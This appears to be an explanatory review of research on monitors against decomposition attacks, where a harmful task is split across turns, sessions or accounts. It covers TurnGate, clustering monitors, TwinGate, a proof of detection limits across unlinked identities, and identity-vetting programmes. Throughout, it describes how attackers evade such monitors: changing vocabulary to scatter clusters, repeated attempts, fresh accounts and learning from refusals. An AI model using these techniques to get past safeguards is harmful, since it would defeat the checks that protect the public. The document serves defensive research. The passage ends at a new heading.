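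TurnGate is a small model, Qwen3-4B, first trained on turns labelled "pass" or "block". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for blocking at the right turn and penalised early, missed and mistaken blocks. The table gives results, as percentages of dialogues, for goals that were not in the training data.

| Monitor | Harmless: passed | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at the completing answer |
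|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sequential monitor, Qwen3-4B | 89.8 | 83.1 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | 64.8 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Untrained monitor with answers, GPT-5.2 | 82.6 | 78.7 | 7.3 | 13.9 |
| TurnGate | 83.4 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 |

TurnGate missed far fewer attacks than the others, but it blocked 16.6% of the harmless dialogues. That rate would be far too high across a whole product. It should be lower on ordinary traffic, since few people discuss chemistry or hacking in the same terms as an attacker. The people who do are mostly chemists and security staff, and they might well be blocked at close to the 16.6% rate.

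Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor that can't read the answers is at an inherent disadvantage. The argument is sound, but these results don't show that reading the answers made TurnGate better. GPT-5.2, used as an untrained monitor, missed nearly twice as many attacks when it received the answers as when it didn't, although it also blocked fewer harmless dialogues. TurnGate's advantage may therefore come mostly from training on conversations of this type.

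That training carries over only partly to other subjects. When Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate on chemistry alone, it missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity version missed 41.2% of the chemistry attacks, compared with 11.8% for the chemistry version. A provider would need training data for every subject it wanted to protect, including ones it had not anticipated.

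Persistent attackers also did better. In a live test where the attacker could change course after each block, it succeeded on 26% of goals with five attempts to probe the system and on just under 68% with 25. TurnGate judges only the conversation it has let through so far, so blocked attempts don't count against the next one.

### Raising the alarm in time

Timing matters even more when the target model is an agent, because nobody can recall data that an agent has sent out. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the action that achieves the overall goal. If Maria's assistant arranges the party, the window might open when it buys the tickets meant to get Tom out of the way and close when it sends the invitations. An alarm about the cake would be too early, and one after the invitations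 went out would be too late.

Their benchmark extends the split tasks in DecomposedHarm into full agent transcripts. A Gemma model wrote the assistant's side of each conversation and simulated its tool results. In a harder version, each gap between harmful requests had a 50% chance of containing a harmless one. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, which differed in how much of the transcript they received and whether they judged the conversation's content or the agent's latest action.

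Monitors that judged the agent's actions did well by the usual measure, scoring 0.95. This means that a randomly chosen harmful transcript had a 95% chance of being rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. But all the monitors were poor at raising their first alarm inside the harm window, even though the window was typically ten messages long.

The usual measure hides this failure because it counts an alarm anywhere in the transcript as a success. The scoring in the 2025 paper was also generous, since it counted any alarm at or before the critical request as a success. A monitor could then do well on attacks by flagging the first message of every conversation, and only the harmless conversations would reveal the problem. Pramod and colleagues let their monitors wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, so even a well-timed alarm in this benchmark could come from a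 monitor that raises too many false alarms for a real product.

### One account over many sessions

A provider that links sessions through a shared account, like the defender in the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues, has to combine evidence from many messages instead of searching the history for a single incriminating one. The researchers found that a language model's internal representations of jailbreak prompts were close to those of the forbidden questions. The pieces of split questions were mostly close to biology questions that models answer freely, and each piece looked more harmless when a question was split into more pieces.

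Brown and colleagues also cite the case of a man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. According to press reports, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. If he asked all three questions from one account, a monitor could have read them together. They are more worrying together than separately, but a sport shooter planning a holiday party might ask the same questions. A longer history gives the monitor more evidence, but it doesn't always show what the person intends.

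### Searching for related requests across accounts

When the pieces arrive from different accounts, the monitor must first select which requests to read together, because the service has far too many recent conversations to give them all to a language model. In their 2026 study of agents, Brown and colleagues built an online monitor, meaning one that decides while requests are still arriving. It handles each new request as follows.

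1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and its conversation and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar lists.
3. The system compares this list with the centre of every existing cluster, which is a group of similar earlier transcripts. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster. Otherwise it starts a new one.
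4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious transcripts and drops duplicates. If the new request has a fairly high score, or if several moderately suspicious transcripts have built up in the cluster, the system escalates the case.
5. A second model reads the request alongside the most suspicious related transcripts and decides whether to allow or refuse it.

Suppose the town's shared security office receives a copy of every order. A clerk files each order in the folder whose contents it most resembles. When a folder contains enough slightly odd orders, a colleague reads them side by side. Her instructions are to take a pattern across several customers more seriously than repetition by one. The second model in the online monitor has similar instructions.

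Clustering reduces the number of comparisons. If 100,000 earlier transcripts form 500 clusters, for example, each new request requires 500 comparisons instead of 100,000. The system also rarely escalates requests. For about 99% of requests, the delay was close to that of the ordinary monitor, and the other 1% or so took noticeably longer.

### What the online monitor caught

The test used the distributed attack in which a weak supervising model gives parts of a security exercise to stronger helpers. Brown and colleagues hid the helpers' conversations among transcripts of agents writing code and browsing the web. The larger test had 27,200 benign conversations and 272 harmful ones, a ratio of 100 to 1.

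With that much background traffic, the online monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. The two monitors used the same model and safety instructions, so the gain came from reading related transcripts.

Brown and colleagues write that the online monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large, but the results they quote don't show this clearly. With ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the online monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of attacks at false-positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%, while the ordinary monitor caught 75.0% at 2.72%. The online monitor led by roughly 6 to 12 percentage points, compared with 11 in the larger test.

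In these tests, catching the same share of attacks caused more false alarms in heavier traffic. This is probably because each piece of an attack then has more harmless neighbours, so the clusters contain more irrelevant material. To catch 85.0% of attacks in the larger test, the online monitor had to refuse 4.30% of benign conversations, while the ordinary monitor would have had to refuse 9.01%.

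The online monitor also caught attacks sooner. On a measure of the slowest cases, it allowed 25.4 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37.2 for the ordinary monitor. Part of this improvement comes from catching more attacks (85.0% versus 68.3% at these settings), because a missed attack counts at its full length.

Six people with access to the monitor's scores and cluster assignments then spent two months attacking successive versions of it. They found that changing vocabulary could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the escalation. Ambiguous transcripts also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. In response, the researchers redesigned the monitor to match each request to a set of related clusters and rank the stored evidence by suspicion.

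During the exercise, the monitor also became more likely to refuse ordinary jailbreaks as attempts accumulated, because people tended to reuse versions of the same prompt, even after switching accounts. A stateful monitor may therefore be worth having even for a provider that rarely faces decomposition attacks.

### When most alarms are false

The test contained 27,200 benign conversations and 272 harmful ones. With a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor wrongly refused about 400 benign conversations. Even if it had refused every harmful one, about 60% of its refusals would have been mistakes.

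Real services have much more traffic. At the same rate, a provider with a million conversations a day would wrongly refuse about 14,700 of them daily. Reviewing these refusals by hand at five minutes each would take 1,225 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 150 people.

The share of refusals that are correct also depends on how common attacks are. Let $\pi$ be the share of conversations that are harmful, $d$ the share of harmful conversations that the monitor refuses, and $f$ the false-positive rate. Then

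$$\text{share of refusals that are correct} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table applies this formula to a million conversations a day, with $f$ at 1.47%. It assumes a perfect $d$ of 1, so a real monitor would do worse.

| Harmful conversations | Benign conversations refused | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14,553 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 14,685 | 6.4% |
| 10 | 14,700 | 0.07% |

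In the first row, harmful conversations are about as common as in the larger test. In the last row, one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and the provider refuses 1,470 legitimate conversations for each harmful one. Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the actual rate. For dangerous split tasks, the rate could be lower than in any row.

Improving $d$ can't fix this, since the table is already based on a monitor that catches every attack. The provider has to reduce $f$. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's classifiers, the online monitor would flag only 500 conversations in a million, but it would presumably also catch fewer attacks.

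A provider can also respond to an alarm with something milder than a refusal, such as a slower, more careful check. If a second check overturned 99% of the wrong refusals, 147 a day would remain. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If a security consultant's work sets off the first check, it will often set off the second for the same reason.

### Why similar wording is a poor guide to purpose

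An online monitor can only assess the transcripts it retrieves, and most embedding models group texts by subject. Maria's order for a cake for thirty is almost identical to orders for ordinary family birthdays and has little in common with her cinema booking. A search for similar orders will therefore return other people's cake orders and miss her bookings for the hall, the band and the tickets.

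Liao and colleagues give the harmless example of a robotics project, whose builder might ask separate questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. None of these questions is a rewording of another, but the answers all go into one machine. Attacks on image classifiers are easier to search for because the attacker has to send many near-copies of one picture. However, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) point out in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that harmless stills from a security camera can look like such an attack.

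The online monitor nevertheless worked fairly well with a commercial embedding model, probably because the attackers were agents working on the same target. Their transcripts could share file names, commands and fragments of data, even when each described a different job. Brown and colleagues say their method helps when the pieces leave enough repeated, related evidence. The cluster-scattering problem fits this explanation, since a change of vocabulary removed some of what the transcripts had in common. A person who asks separate factual questions leaves much less of this evidence, so the results for agents may not apply to question-answering attacks.

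### Learning to match by purpose

Researchers can instead train an embedding model to place requests close together when they serve the same goal. Liao and colleagues did this with IntentAlign-MiniLM, which has only 22 million parameters. For each new request, the model retrieves earlier requests from any session that seem to share its purpose, and a guard model then classifies the whole group. IntentAlign-MiniLM found related requests better than much larger general-purpose embedding models did when tested on goals it had not seen in training. Each guard model in the study also detected more harmful requests with IntentAlign-MiniLM than with any other trained retriever.

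In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to one long stream of requests without account information, names, sessions or internet addresses. Their monitor uses two embedding models, one for wording and one for purpose.

The researchers trained the purpose model on sets of requests made by splitting harmful goals. Training pulls the pieces of each goal together and pushes harmless requests away from them. It doesn't pull the harmless requests towards one another, because that would squeeze unrelated topics such as coding and casual chat into a small space near the harmful ones. The training data also includes each goal in full. For Tom's party, "arrange a surprise party for Tom" would link the requests about the cake, the band and the tickets, which otherwise have no obvious connection. TwinGate performed much worse when trained without the complete goals.

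TwinGate first checks whether a new request is nearly identical in wording to an earlier one. If so, it repeats the earlier verdict, so a harmless question doesn't become suspicious just because many people ask it. Otherwise, it finds the earlier request with the most similar purpose and blocks the new one if the two are close enough. The first piece of an attack normally gets through because there is nothing yet to match it with.

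The test data came from a collection of 3.62 million requests, which included pieces of 8,681 harmful goals. TwinGate blocked at least one piece of about 77% of the attacks, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. On average, the first block came at request 2.65, by which time the attacker had between one and two answers. The researchers also tried requiring more than one matching request before a block:

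| Matches required | Attacks with at least one block | Average position of first block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

The training for purpose was essential, because the results were far worse when the researchers replaced the purpose model with a large general-purpose one. This is the best evidence in these studies that similar wording is not enough, at least when the pieces are short questions rather than agents' transcripts.

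TwinGate also did well against attackers who adapted. An automated attacker succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, about 9% against TwinGate, and 18% against TwinGate when it could use the exact workings of the purpose model. Extra attempts barely helped against TwinGate but helped a great deal against TurnGate. Sun and colleagues explain that TwinGate keeps failed attempts in its memory, which makes the next one easier to recognise.

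The system can store only a limited number of requests. One of the graphics processors in the test could hold six million, and the system could handle more than 1,700 a second, so at full speed it would fill that space in about an hour. Merging similar entries helped, and detection held up when there was room for only a quarter of the traffic. Even so, the longer the period over which a provider wants to connect requests, the more storage it needs.

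### Comparing the results

These percentages are not a ranking, because each monitor had different information and had to leave a different set of people alone.

| Monitor | What it reads | Benign traffic in the test | Attacks caught | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | One conversation, including answers | Dialogues on the same subjects as the attacks | 82.3% | 16.6% of dialogues |
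| Online monitor | Agent transcripts from all accounts | Coding and web-browsing agents, 100 for each harmful conversation | 65.8% | 1.47% of conversations |
| TwinGate | Requests only, with no account data | General instructions, screened by a safety filter | about 77% | under 0.2% of requests |

The last column gives TwinGate's mistakes per request but the online monitor's per conversation. If TwinGate made mistakes independently on 0.2% of requests, it would interrupt about 2% of ten-request conversations, slightly more than the online monitor's 1.47%.

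The choice of benign traffic probably matters more. Sun and colleagues discarded every benign request that a safety filter had flagged. This sensibly kept harmful material out of the harmless set, but it also removed many of the legitimate requests that a monitor is most likely to get wrong. The online monitor's background traffic came largely from standard collections of programming and web tasks, which include few examples of people testing the security of their own systems. The instructions for its second model include a warning that the policy may block legitimate defensive work. Both false-positive rates therefore probably underestimate how often the monitors would wrongly flag chemists, biologists and security staff.

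TurnGate's test posed the most realistic version of this difficulty, because the harmless dialogues shared vocabulary with the attacks. Its false-positive rate was much higher, even though its task was the easiest in every other respect, with all the pieces in one conversation and the answers included.

The choice of benign traffic can also make a competing monitor look bad. Sun and colleagues tested a version of the 2025 sequential monitor that kept a fixed number of recent requests. It wrongly flagged more than 10% of benign requests, had delays approaching a second, and had less than a tenth of TwinGate's capacity. But its designers meant it for one person's conversation. In an anonymous stream, the recent requests probably came from many strangers, and a monitor that treats them as one person's will detect harmful plans where there are none.

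A more demanding test would add the matched benign requests to the anonymous stream, so that for every attacker who splits a task across accounts, there are several legitimate users who each want one of the same pieces. In the town, that means mixing Maria's orders with those of a family that needs a cake for thirty, a club that wants the hall on Saturday, and two friends going to the cinema. None of these three studies reports how often its monitor would wrongly link such legitimate users to an attack.

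## What monitors cannot infer when accounts are unlinked

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues published a test that did include matched benign requests, which are legitimate requests for the same capability an attacker wants. Their paper, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, also proves how well any monitor could do when accounts are unlinked. The test and the proofs both rest on the observation that a piece of a split task is harmful only because of where its answer goes, and the provider has no record of that.

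### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose the town's shared security office receives three orders from customers with no known connection. They might be strangers, or they might all be helping Maria.

| Entry in the log | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Anna orders a cake for thirty | Her parents' anniversary | Tom's party |
| Ben hires a hall for Saturday evening | A chess tournament | Tom's party |
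| Carla buys two cinema tickets for Saturday | A night out with her sister | Getting Tom out of the way |

The names, times, wording and payment details are the same in both worlds, so the office has the same information about Anna's order and must make the same decision in each. If it decides by tossing a coin, suppose the coin lands the same way in both. When Ben's order arrives, the log is still identical, including the decision about Anna, so the decision about Ben is the same too. The same reasoning applies to Carla and to every later order.

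If the office allows all three orders, Tom gets a surprise party in one world but not in the other. The office could prevent the party by refusing everyone, but it still would not know which world it was in.

More analysis of the log does not help distinguish the two worlds. A provider can calculate suspicion scores, write summaries, have the model draft an answer and inspect it, or examine the model's internal activity, but these methods all start from the same requests, so they give the same results in both worlds. Sun and colleagues prove this for any signal the service derives from its log. Evidence from outside the log, such as proof of who the customers are or what they do with the answers, could still differ.

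By this argument, the office cannot be certain, but it may still be able to guess well. If most groups of orders like these turned out to be for surprise parties, the office could refuse them all and usually be right. The harm from this policy would depend on how many honest customers produce the same pattern. To quantify that harm, Sun and colleagues consider the case in which nothing in the log makes the attacker's request more suspicious than honest requests for the same thing.

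### The minimum cost of stopping one attempt

The monitor in the proof has the log's complete history and unlimited computing power, and it can also be given an exact list of which capability each request provides. Real monitors have less, so they cannot outperform it.

Suppose Maria needs a cake, a hall, a band and cinema tickets, and has one chance to get each. In the same month, 40 other customers order a similar cake, 6 hire a hall, 9 hire a band and 200 buy two cinema tickets. The office cannot tell Maria's hall booking from the other 6, so any rule it uses will, on average, be as likely to refuse each of theirs as hers. To be certain of stopping her at the hall, it must also refuse all 6 honest customers. Stopping her at the baker's would mean refusing 40, so stopping her at the hall affects the fewest honest customers.

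Let $D$ be the sum of these minimum costs over all forbidden tasks, and let $B$ be the number of matched benign requests that the provider expects to block. The lowest attack success rate that any monitor can achieve is then

$$\text{attack success} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right).$$

If the party is the only forbidden task, $D$ is 6. An office willing to turn away 1.5 honest customers on average can reduce Maria's chance of success to 75%, but no lower. If a second forbidden task has a rarest piece with 4 honest buyers, $D$ rises to 10. Turning away the same average number of honest customers then leaves each attacker with an 85% chance.

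The office can reach this limit by privately tossing a weighted coin that lands heads with probability $B/D$. If it lands heads, the office refuses every request for the rarest piece of each task. If it lands tails, the office refuses nothing. The same toss must cover all the tasks, because with a separate toss for each, every task would have the same chance of getting through as before, but at least one out of dozens almost certainly would.

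Sun and colleagues work through a case with 91 tasks made up of 365 different pieces, each matched to one benign request. Stopping a task means blocking one benign request, so $D$ is 91 and full protection blocks 91 of the 365 benign requests, or 24.9%. A provider willing to block only 1% of them could block 3.65 on average, which leaves attackers with a 96% chance of success.

A larger set contains 11,393 matched benign requests, with between 10 and 53 for each piece. Full protection requires blocking 17.5% of these requests, a smaller share than in the previous set, because demand is uneven and the monitor can block the rarest piece of each task. Blocking 1% still leaves attackers with a 94% chance of success. Doubling the number of honest users for every piece would not change these percentages.

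A provider that cared about stopping only some of the 91 tasks could block fewer benign requests. If it stopped only the quarter of tasks that require the least such blocking, it would block 2.2% of the matched benign requests, but those tasks may not be the most dangerous.

### Why regular customers make defence cheap

The 17.5% figure applies when every honest request comes from a new account, as the attacker's requests do. But many honest users are regulars, and a monitor can take advantage of this. Suppose a school orders a large cake from the baker every week, and he refuses the first such order from any customer he doesn't know. The school loses only its first cake, while an attacker who orders once under a new name is always refused.

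Sun and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on the same 11,393 requests, but with all the honest requests for each piece coming from one recognisable account. The rule stopped every attack and blocked 91 of the matched benign requests (about 0.8%), one first order for each task.

Other groupings of the honest requests gave results between these extremes. Across 800 random groupings, attackers typically had an 80% chance of success against a monitor that could block 1% of the matched benign requests. For the middle 90% of groupings, that chance ranged from 36% to 91%.

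Nobody outside the companies knows where real traffic falls in this range. A laboratory that has used the same business account for years would resemble the school, while a student who opens a free account to ask one question would resemble the attacker.

### Why repeated attempts remove the advantage

The baker's rule works because the attacker asks only once. If Maria can come back under another name, the baker must refuse every unfamiliar customer at least twice to stop her, including honest newcomers who return after a refusal.

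Let $R$ be the number of attempts that each customer can make for a piece, and let $\beta$ be the share of matched benign requests that the provider blocks, with repeat requests included. Let $d$ be the share that it would have to block for full protection against a single attempt. The limit becomes

$$\text{attack success} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\beta}{d\,[R - (R-1)\beta]}\right).$$

When $\beta$ is small, the expression in square brackets is close to $R$, so the same budget of refusals gives roughly $1/R$ as much protection. The table shows the results for a provider that blocks 1% of matched benign requests.

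| Attempts per piece | Honest users recognisable ($d$ = 0.8%) | Honest users not recognisable ($d$ = 17.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 94% |
| 2 | 37% | 97% |
| 16 | 92% | 99.6% |

This result depends on what the provider counts. If it counts refusals, an honest user who is refused on all five attempts adds five to the total. That user adds only one if the provider counts users who never get an answer. Sun and colleagues prove that, with this second count, the limit stays the same however many attempts people make. The monitor would have to keep refusing these users every time they asked.

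If a monitor refuses a request only some of the time, an attacker can get through by repeating it. Suppose the monitor allows any request for a needed piece 10% of the time, independently of earlier attempts, and the task has four pieces. An attacker's chance of getting all four is 0.01% with one attempt at each piece, 18% with ten, and 98% with fifty. To prevent this, the monitor has to refuse at least one necessary piece every time. If honest users' requests for that piece look the same, it must refuse those too.

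After each decision to allow or refuse a request, the attacker knows whether the request went through, but the provider does not know whether a refusal stopped an attacker or an ordinary user. In simulations, an automated attacker that learned only from these decisions typically succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach. The simulated service kept the same defences throughout, whereas a real provider might change them in response.

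### A test with matched requests

For the experiment, Sun and colleagues used the same kind of programming tasks as in their study of planning. They kept 91 tasks that an attacker could complete without a monitor. Language models rewrote each piece for a harmless setting to produce the matched benign requests. The researchers kept a rewritten request only if the target model's answer passed the same automatic tests as the attacker's piece.

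They also added ordinary traffic, mostly real conversations with ChatGPT. In repeated runs, they rotated which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so a monitor could not succeed by recognising the wording of the original attack. A monitor was allowed to block at most 1% of the matched benign requests and 0.5% of the ordinary ones.

The ten policies were no monitor, eight monitors that a provider could run, and one that used the researchers' record of which piece each request supplied. The researchers chose the settings on separate data, then scored the policies on 21 tasks with 2,491 matched benign requests and on 23 tasks from new families with 629 such requests. The table gives percentages for attackers who had one attempt at each piece.

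| Policy | Attack success, main test | Matched benign requests blocked | Attack success, new families | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian, a per-query filter | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clustering monitor | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Sequential monitor | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
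| Judge with a list of forbidden tasks | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Judge with neutral summaries of requests | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Matching to known pieces | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Exact record of pieces, all users together | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

No policy that stayed within both limits reduced attack success below 97%. Some of the settings transferred badly to the new families, most obviously for the sequential monitor, which blocked 64.7% of matched benign requests instead of 1%. But even with settings chosen in hindsight, the lowest attack success rate among the monitors that the researchers could retune was 96.3% with 1% of matched benign requests blocked, and 60.3% with 10% blocked. Stopping every attack required blocking 65.4%.

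The monitors could not distinguish an attack piece from an honest request for the same thing. Across 1,381 settings, the typical monitor blocked attack pieces only 1.03 times as often as matched benign requests. Poor understanding of requests alone does not explain this, since five of the eight scoring methods rated a randomly chosen attack piece above a randomly chosen ordinary request at least 96.9% of the time.

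The policy with the exact record had the same difficulty. When it treated all users as one person, it stopped every attack but also blocked 22.3% of the matched benign requests, because pieces requested by unrelated users added up to a forbidden task. Some of those requests were blocked only because the policy had to decide before later requests arrived. With hindsight, it would have needed to block about 17%. When the policy kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no requests and so stopped no attacks, because every attack piece came from a new account. A database auditor has the same problem deciding whether two users, Ravi and Sofia, are working together.

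The experiment also confirmed that a second attempt at each piece greatly helps the attacker. In a check that a good monitor could score well on the test, the word-pattern classifier held attack success to 8.75% and the matching monitor held it to zero. When the attacker could try each piece once more, both figures rose to about 99%.

Monitors did better when fewer honest users wanted the same pieces. With only one matched benign request for each attack request, the sequential monitor held attackers' first-attempt success rate to 40% on the new families, and the judge with neutral summaries held it to 65%. After five attempts, the success rates were 84% and 100%, respectively.

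### Why earlier monitors did better

Earlier studies were more encouraging. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an early version of the paper that introduced the BSD questions, reported that stateful defences "show promise". TwinGate, from an earlier paper by Sun and colleagues, and Brown and colleagues' online monitor both caught most of the attacks in their own tests, but those tests gave them easier evidence to work with.

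In the BSD study, the defender already had all of an attacker's queries together. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues also keeps each attack in a single transcript, though it includes benign counterparts to the harmful transcripts.

TwinGate and the online monitor had to find the pieces among other people's requests, but most of those requests were for something else. TwinGate's benign traffic consisted of general instructions and harmless tasks that the researchers had split up. Grouping requests by purpose, as TwinGate does, works only if an attacker's pieces differ from harmless requests. If Maria and a family order the same cake in the same words, TwinGate cannot place her order near her cinema booking and the family's order far from it.

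The online monitor could also use details that the attacking agents' transcripts shared, such as file names. Unrelated programmers would rarely share these, so they are evidence of a connection, and the August limits do not apply where such evidence exists.

The two papers led by Sun also reach different conclusions about repeated attempts. Repeated attempts barely helped attackers against TwinGate because it stored the failed ones. Those records also count against honest users who send the same requests, so a monitor can use them against attackers only by refusing more honest users.

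The difference in traffic probably isn't the whole explanation, because the August versions of these monitors had weaknesses of their own. Four of them used a language model with only two billion parameters as the judge and gave it only the first 400 characters of each request. Every matched benign request began with a block of background text because of how the researchers had made it. In all but 3 of the 2,491 cases in the main test, the judge's 400 characters ended before the actual request began.

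TwinGate originally received less than 5% of a typical request. When set to stay within the limit for matched benign requests, it blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic, which competition from matched users cannot explain. After Sun and colleagues corrected the input, TwinGate recognised attack pieces better, but still no setting blocked anything while staying within both limits.

The August scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the original monitors would do at their best. The proof and the policy with the exact record are stronger evidence because neither depends on how well a particular model reads a request.

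### How far the limits apply

The limits are strictest when the log contains no sign of which request is the attacker's. A weak sign would loosen them only a little. If a monitor could block attack pieces twice as often as matched benign requests, full protection in the large data set would mean blocking 8.8% of benign requests instead of 17.5%. To reduce that to 1%, the monitor would have to block attack pieces about 17.5 times as often as matched benign requests.

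The benign requests in the experiment were also artificial. Each piece had 10 to 53 matched requests, depending on how many usable versions the language models wrote, not on how many people want that piece. The researchers also selected tasks for which every piece had at least ten. The 17.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of what a real provider would have to block. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that public data do not show who pools answers, or reliably show which accounts belong together.

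A provider could also argue that 17.5% or even 25% is acceptable, because it applies only to people who want one of the sensitive pieces. In one of the simulated traffic mixes, such requests made up 0.061% of benign traffic. Blocking a quarter of them would affect only about 0.016% of all benign requests, less than the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's classifiers. Sun and colleagues reject this way of counting because adding unrelated traffic lowers the share of benign requests that any monitor blocks without making it better at finding attackers. A provider might still accept this level of blocking for a few very dangerous tasks, but the burden would fall entirely on people who needed those pieces for legitimate work, and the provider would need a reliable way to recognise the pieces.

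All the tasks were synthetic programs, and the target was a model that DeepSeek could change at any time. The proofs do not depend on programming, but the measured percentages might differ considerably for chemistry or biology. They might also change if several forbidden tasks needed the same piece, because one refusal could then block more than one task. When the researchers assumed that tasks shared 80% of their pieces, the loss from full protection fell from 17.5% to 13.4%.

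The proofs also assume that honest users want every necessary piece. If one piece has no legitimate use, like the locksmith's help in Maria's case, the provider can stop that task without refusing any honest user. The experiment could not measure how often this happens because the researchers excluded such tasks.

Finally, the attacker in the model can get as many new identities as needed, and the provider can't link them. The resellers that Anthropic described do supply accounts on a large scale, but customers have to pay for them, and shared payment methods exposed some of the accounts. What users write can also link their accounts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) studies how well language models can match one person's pseudonymous accounts across platforms or time periods. If a provider could do this with its own users, the proofs' assumption that it can't link accounts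 would no longer hold. However, an online profile usually reveals much more about its owner than a request for one part of a program does.

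## Identity checks, limited access and stored records

The limits that Sun and colleagues proved apply to a provider that has only its request log and faces an attacker with unlimited new identities. A provider can change those conditions by finding out who its customers are, making extra accounts expensive, reserving some capabilities for people it has vetted, running the work on its own computers, or exchanging information with other companies. It also decides how long to keep the log. Each measure requires someone to give up money, time or privacy. The evidence for them is mostly indirect, because the published experiments test monitors rather than identity checks or account prices.

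### Proof of identity

If the town's security office asked every customer for a passport, Maria could not place four orders as four different people. The office would know that the orders came from the same person, which it could never infer from their wording, and a ban would apply to Maria rather than to an email address.

OpenAI announced an identity check in April 2025 for organisations that wanted its latest models through its API, the connection that lets other software use a model. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected developers to need government photo ID from a permitted country, and thought the check would tie each developer to one organisation. The analyst Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the check verifies organisations, not individual users. Anyone using a verified organisation's account therefore benefits from its verified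 status.

Payment details are a cheaper way to link accounts. But if an attacker buys access from a reseller, a passport or card check identifies only the reseller. Identity checks also fail if Maria's friends each place one order under their own names. The checks work best against a person acting alone, and they exclude honest people who have no accepted document or live in an unsupported country.

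### The price of another account

The cost of opening accounts deters mass copying much more than it deters a single split task. If a new account costs $20 in fees and effort, an attacker who uses a new account for each of four pieces pays $80, while copying Claude through 24,000 accounts would cost $480,000. Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make in a given time, have the same weakness. They would have slowed the 2025 espionage campaign, which made several requests per second, but a person asking six questions would never reach them.

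Both measures are more effective against attackers who need repeated attempts to get past a monitor. At $20 per account, 16 attempts at each of four pieces would cost $1,280 instead of $80 if every attempt needed a new account. A well-funded group could still afford that. A student with a single question would pay the same price per account, so raising it enough to stop the group would shut out the student first.

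### Vetted access to sensitive pieces

A provider can refuse a sensitive request from the public but allow it from customers it has checked. In the earlier example, the office could be sure of stopping Maria only if it also refused the six honest customers who wanted to hire a hall. If five of the six register in advance, the office can refuse everyone who has not registered. It then turns away only one honest customer, and it stops Maria unless she registers too.

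Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated on 6 October 2026, describes three tiers of access for security work that Claude would otherwise block.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming weaknesses | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
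| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For the Red Team tier, an organisation must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts their outgoing network connections. It must supply evidence of its work, such as a testing accreditation or a redacted report. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government. Everyone in the programme must accept data retention, except organisations with an exemption for the most capable models.

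OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the programme started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who provide more proof. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals go through a government ID check and "know your customer" checks like a bank's. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, they also need a paid plan and a physical security key. An organisation's application answers become part of its contract with OpenAI, so a false answer could have legal consequences.

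Access to biological capabilities depends partly on which product a customer can get. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cyber and biology, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anyone can use Fable, but only approved partners can use Mythos, the less restricted version. That approval would not by itself show whether a biologist's separate questions belonged to one dangerous project.

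Vetting hinders a decomposition attack only if at least one necessary piece is sensitive enough to require it. Anthropic tells customers they can review code or fix known weaknesses without its vetting programme. If every piece of a split task is ordinary work like this, the attacker never encounters the check.

### Where the work runs

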